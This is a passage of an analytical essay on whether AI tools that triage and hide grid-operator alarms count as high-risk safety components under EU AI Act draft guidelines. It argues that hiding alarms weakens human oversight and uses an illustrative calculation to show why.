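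A vendor that promises to stop operators from missing critical alarms is describing a safety purpose. If the vendor promises only to save time, the second route may still apply. If the tool hides an overload alarm and the line then trips, cutting off a town's supply, the tool's failure has plainly contributed to harm. The vendor could reply that the tool only arranges information, that the relays still protect the line and that an operator makes every decision.

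The case for calling the tool a safety component depends partly on the site's design. If protected alarms have their own panel and the raw list is one key press away, a malfunction removes less of the operator's protection. The case is much stronger if the tool controls the only alarm display. A program that searches last year's alarms for a monthly report probably isn't a safety component.

McCann FitzGerald reads the draft as a narrow test with several conditions that must all be met, while SRD stresses that the second route can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. Both readings are defensible, so vendors and utilities may disagree about how the draft applies to the same tool.

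Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes an exemption that takes some listed systems out of the high-risk class under strict conditions, but does not cover complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions. A tool that adds notes to a complete alarm list has a better claim to the exemption than one that chooses which alarms an operator sees. A utility that plans to allow hiding alarms before December 2027 would be wise to prepare for the high-risk duties, since a good approval file already contains most of the necessary records.

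### A human in the loop who cannot see the alarm

CISA recommends keeping a human in the loop for decisions and expects this oversight to help catch the AI's errors. Oversight works when the person can see what the AI did. CISA also warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. A triage system that hides alarms deliberately makes operators rely on it in this way, because they can't see the alarms it hides.

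Suppose, for illustration, that a tool makes 100 mistakes about urgent alarms and that operators recognise 60 per cent of the mistakes they look at. If each mistake is a wrong note beside a visible alarm, and operators look at all of them, they correct 60. If each mistake hides the alarm, and operators open the hidden list in time in only 10 cases, they correct six, even though they are just as skilled. Whatever the real figures, operators can correct a mistake that hides an alarm only if they open the list in time.

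The operator could instead approve each alarm before the tool hides it. In a flood of 150 alarms where the tool would hide 135, this would take more than 11 minutes at five seconds per alarm, but the overload on the parallel line allows only six. The operator would also have to read all 135 alarms, which is the work the tool was supposed to remove.

When the tool hides alarms, people have to exercise control before and after an alarm flood. Beforehand, engineers decide which classes of alarm the tool may hide and which alarms it must leave alone. Afterwards, reviewers check what it hid. During the flood, a check protects known critical alarms by displaying them whatever the model's score. If nobody thought to protect an alarm, the monthly review may find the mistake weeks after the operator needed to know. An approval file that lists "operator in the loop" as a safeguard should therefore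 name the screen on which the operator would see the alarm and state how soon it would appear there.
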